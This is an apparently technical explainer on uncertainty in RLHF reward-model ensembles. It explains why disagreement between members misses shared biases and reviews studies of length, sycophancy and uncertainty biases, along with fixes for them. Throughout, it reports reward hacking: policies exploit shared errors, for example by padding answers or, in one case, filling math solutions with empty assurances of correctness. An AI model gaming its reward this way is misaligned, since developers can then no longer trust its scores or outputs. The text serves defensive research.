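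According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles can miss shared errors because they tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, although they tend to estimate it well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. RLHF can move the policy's responses into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness.

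The evidence that all the reward models agreed is stronger for the changes in the summaries than for the increase in lists. The researchers also trained a policy on each reward model alone. All five factuality policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, but only three of the five dialogue policies reached the point where about 50% of their responses were lists. The other two reward models may have rewarded lists less, in which case averaging the scores hid a real disagreement that a penalty for disagreement might have caught.

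### Why the spread cannot show a shared error

Call a member's error the difference between the score it gives a response and the score it should give. Suppose each member's error averages zero over many responses and has variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

Var(average error) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

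Disagreement depends on how far the errors lie from their own average. The squared deviations have an expected sum of Kσ² − K · Var(average error). Dividing by K − 1 gives

expected variance between members = K[σ² − Var(average error)] / (K − 1) = σ²(1 − ρ).

These formulas, which also appear in the earlier discussion of how members differ, give an error variance of 0.84 and an expected variance between members of 0.20 when σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and there are five members. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* expresses the benefit of averaging as an effective number of independent members, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which is 1.19 for five members and only 1.25 for a hundred.

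A bias that all the members share adds error but no disagreement. If every member also overrates lists by 2 points, the average does too, and each member's deviation from the average stays the same. The mean squared error of the average on lists rises from 0.84 to 4.84, but the expected variance between members is still 0.20.

Best-of-n then selects for whatever error remains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that, if extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, the ensemble overrates the response it selects by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the error variance of the ensemble's mean. For the best of 64 responses, this limit is 2.6 points with either five or a hundred members if their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, and 1.3 points with five members whose errors are independent.

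A better measure of spread would not reveal shared errors, because the scores lack the necessary information. If all five members score a response 5, its true quality may be 5, or it may be 2, with every member scoring it 3 points too high. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

A small amount of outside evidence may help considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy trained on its own judgments of its math solutions learned to fill the solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Most of the four judges described earlier endorsed similar formulaic reasoning. When the single judge was given the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through long training, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Open-ended questions don't have known answers like these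 math problems do, so it is less clear what evidence would serve the same purpose for them.

### Where shared errors come from

Preference data are the most direct cause of shared errors, since every member learns the labelers' habits, such as a slight preference for longer summaries or a tendency to miss certain false claims. Using a new pretraining seed or giving each member a different random sample of the comparisons can't change this, because the labels still reflect the same habits.

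A new seed can partly change what ensemble members inherit from pretraining text, but it can't remove a bias found throughout that text. Switching to another model family changes more of what they inherit, as seen in the Llama and Gemma reward models.

Studies conflict on how much using language models from different families reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlated substantially more between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. But in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models with the same pretraining lineage agreed on errors 42.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for pairs with different lineages. Both rates were more than 10 points above chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear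 effect of family when small models made rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of nine language models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges, and did not clearly outperform its best member. None of these four studies tested trained reward models, so their correlations are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a developer should measure how independent an ensemble's members are instead of inferring it from the number of companies that made them.

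Of the causes of shared errors, a new pretraining seed can most affect similar extrapolation, because the data don't determine how scores should behave far from the training examples. But networks with the same architecture and training method may still learn the same simple rules. Suppose the preferred summary is usually about 20 characters longer, and five ensemble members learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters. If the policy adds 300 characters, the mean reward rises by 3.0 points and the standard deviation by only 0.47. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty still leaves a gain of 2.5 points, even if people stop preferring longer summaries after the first 50 extra characters. The penalty could cancel the gain only if new seeds made some members give length almost no weight.

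### Biases in recent reward models

The T5 reward models are small and old, but more recent models also share errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Two are built on Llama 3.1 8B, two on Qwen 3 models of different sizes, and one older model on DeBERTa. Three of the five come from the Skywork series, so they also share a training process.

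To test for length bias, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer and a much longer version of the correct answer for each of a set of grade-school math problems. A reward model without this bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it sees. To test for a bias against uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how much less often the reward model preferred them to wrong ones. To test for sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward model had answered correctly without it.

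| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, normal length | Prefers correct answer, long version | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
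| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized unsure answers, and a user's wrong suggestion often affected their scores. Every model in an ensemble of these could therefore score a confident wrong answer above an unsure correct one. The study did not measure how much the models disagreed, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

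The length results show that trying to remove one shared error can create another. The DeBERTa model favored long answers, while the four newer models penalized them. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Adding the DeBERTa model to an ensemble of the other four would reveal the length bias through disagreement, but the DeBERTa model did no better than guessing on answers of normal length.

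All five also showed position bias, meaning their accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. They tended to score text higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations between score and resemblance averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

### Removing a known bias

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that does not require retraining. For length, they ran a reward model on long and short correct answers, averaged the final-layer embeddings of each group, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p in the embedding space. They then removed that direction from the embedding h of every new response:

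h′ = h − (p · h)p.

Suppose an embedding is (3, 4), p is (1, 0), and the output layer multiplies the two numbers by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. The correction changes the embedding to (0, 4) and lowers the reward from 5.5 to 4. Since each member has its own embedding space, a developer would need to calculate p separately for each one.

The correction worked well for length in some models. The AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on those of normal length changed little. The correction also brought the average loss from sounding unsure close to zero in the four newer models. However, on multiple-choice math problems they could solve, those models had almost always scored a direct correct answer above an unsure one, and after the correction they did so only 60% to 74% of the time. For position bias, the correction produced a significant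 improvement in only three of the five models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the length, position and uncertainty corrections combined. When the reward models chose the best of 64 math solutions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain is small, but this kind of selection puts more pressure on a reward model than scoring fixed pairs does. Fein and colleagues did not test the correction in RLHF.

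The correction worked poorly on sycophancy, apparently because the same direction also carries useful information. On one benchmark, the corrected Skywork model based on Qwen 3 8B sided with a wrong suggestion 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the model had been wrong, a correct suggestion helped it only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%.

### Comparing the policy's responses with the data

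A developer can look for shared biases in the policy's own responses. At each checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, the developer can generate responses to the same 500 prompts and compare their length, format and copying with those of the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. This needs no new labels. If 8% of the responses in the data are lists, the share at a checkpoint has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a rise to 12% would already stand out.

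The difference between preferred and rejected responses helps in interpreting a change in the policy's responses. If preferred summaries are 5 characters longer than rejected ones on average, the data offer little support for a policy that adds 100 characters. A change in format can still be an improvement, and these counts can't show whether the new responses are better. They also miss any feature that the developer didn't measure, including false claims in responses that otherwise look normal.

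Developers who track only the feature they are correcting can miss new problems elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on rewards from a Skywork model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty had caused the problem.

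Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction to the reward removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the true reward of each response is known. The difference appears only in the behavior of a policy trained on the corrected reward. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias.

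### Editing one feature at a time

Counting lists does not show whether the reward models give higher scores to the list format itself or to something that often comes with it, such as more detail. A developer can test this by rewriting 200 of the policy's answers as lists without changing their content, then recording how much each model's score changes. Suppose the five models' average scores rise by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 points. Every model rewards the format itself, but the standard deviation of the increases is only 0.16, so a developer who measured only disagreement would miss the error.

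A preference that all the reward models share is an error only if people don't share it. An average reward increase of 1.2 points for lists implies that people would choose the list about 77% of the time. If people choose it in only 52% of the same 200 pairs, the models overvalue lists, whereas a rate of 75% would justify most of the increase.

Edits can also change more than the developer intended. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, a language model added explanation that lengthened the answers from an average of 171 words to 477. Some of that explanation may have been repetitive or wrong, which would justify a lower score. The developer should edit responses from the current policy where possible, because a feature that has little effect on ordinary responses may have more effect when combined with features that RLHF has already amplified. Like counting, this method can test only the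 features that someone thinks of.

### Labeling high-reward responses

People may notice problems that nobody had listed in advance. The best responses to check are those with high rewards and low disagreement, because training reinforces them without any warning. A developer can take the 10% of the latest checkpoint's responses with the highest mean scores, keep the half with the least disagreement, and draw 300 of them at random. Labelers then compare each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which or how either scored.

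If the ensemble predicts that the new responses will win 90% of these comparisons on average but they win only 70%, the 20-point gap is far larger than the standard error of 2.6 points. The developer may find a shared feature by reading the responses that lost, and can then count how often it occurs or edit it.

A sample of 300 can miss rare errors. If one response in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 does. Labelers can also repeat the habits that caused the errors. If they worked quickly and overlooked false claims in the original data, they will probably overlook them again. At least part of the sample should therefore go to experts or to people with enough time to check the claims.

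Using another reward model as the judge is cheaper but can miss errors that the reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking in RLHF when PaLM 2 judged the policies than when the large T5 reward model did. They concluded that a judge trained on the same preference data can overestimate a policy's quality.

Noise in the judge's scores causes the opposite problem, making the members' shared error look larger than it is. If a judge rates a response one point too low, every member appears to have overrated it by an extra point. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that a judge with an independent error variance of 0.5 would raise the apparent error variance of the ensemble's mean from 0.84 to 1.34 without changing the disagreement between members. The paper proposes using two judges whose errors are unrelated, such as a person and a program that checks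 answers. The covariance between the mean's errors measured against each judge is then 0.84, because the judges' independent noise does not contribute to it.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A response's distance from the preference data can indicate that the ensemble members are extrapolating, even when they agree. One way to measure this distance is to embed the responses with a model outside the ensemble, then average the distance from each new response to its ten nearest neighbors in the preference data. The same calculation on held-out preference data gives a baseline. If 40% of the policy's responses are farther away than 95% of the held-out ones, a developer has less reason to trust the members' agreement on those responses. The Bayesian linear head described earlier measures something similar using the reward model's own embedding.

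However, distance only shows that a response is unfamiliar. An excellent answer in a new style may be far from the data, while a summary that is slightly too long because labelers liked long summaries may be close to it. The result also depends on the embedding. Changing one digit in a medical dose may barely move the embedding, even though it makes the answer dangerous.

### Whether a coverage guarantee survives RLHF

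Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee about their uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval based on how well similar intervals covered known values. The method, UARM, trains a single reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response will receive. The median serves as the reward, and the quantiles divide the rating scale into slices that should be equally probable.

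UARM then uses held-out calibration responses to set how many neighboring slices an interval needs. For each response, it finds the smallest number of slices whose narrowest block contains the actual rating. With 1,000 calibration responses and a target of 90%, it uses the 901st smallest of these numbers for every new response. Slices are wider where the model is less certain, so intervals vary in width.

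During RLHF, a wide interval reduces a response's influence on the update. The method converts the width into a noise variance and multiplies the response's contribution by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance estimates how much the true rewards differ within the group of responses to the prompt. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the multiplier is 0.2.

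The guarantee that at least 90% of intervals contain the actual rating requires the calibration responses and new responses to be exchangeable, which essentially means they behave like random draws from the same source. Pan and colleagues take their calibration responses from the reward model's training data, so the guarantee no longer holds once RLHF changes the policy. For example, if half of the policy's responses become long lists, and the intervals contain the actual rating for only 40% of lists and 90% of other responses, overall coverage falls to 65%. The guarantee also fails under best-of-n sampling, even if the policy stays fixed, because the response with the highest predicted reward is not a random draw.

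Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the intervals less reliable. They describe UARM as a way to reduce reward hacking, but they report results from fixed datasets. On three of these, UARM predicted ratings more accurately than the other methods when each method was tested on the half of the responses it was most certain about. This is evidence that the intervals are useful on familiar responses, but it does not test them on responses a policy has learned to write for a high reward.

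A developer could restore the guarantee for one checkpoint by collecting ratings for a random sample of its responses and recalibrating, but the next policy update would weaken it again. Weighted conformal prediction, one of the methods Pan and colleagues compared with UARM, gives more weight to calibration responses that resemble the new ones, but this can't help if the calibration data contain nothing similar. Even with perfect coverage, the intervals describe the ratings that annotators would give, so if annotators overrate long lists, a narrow interval around the inflated rating will count as correct.
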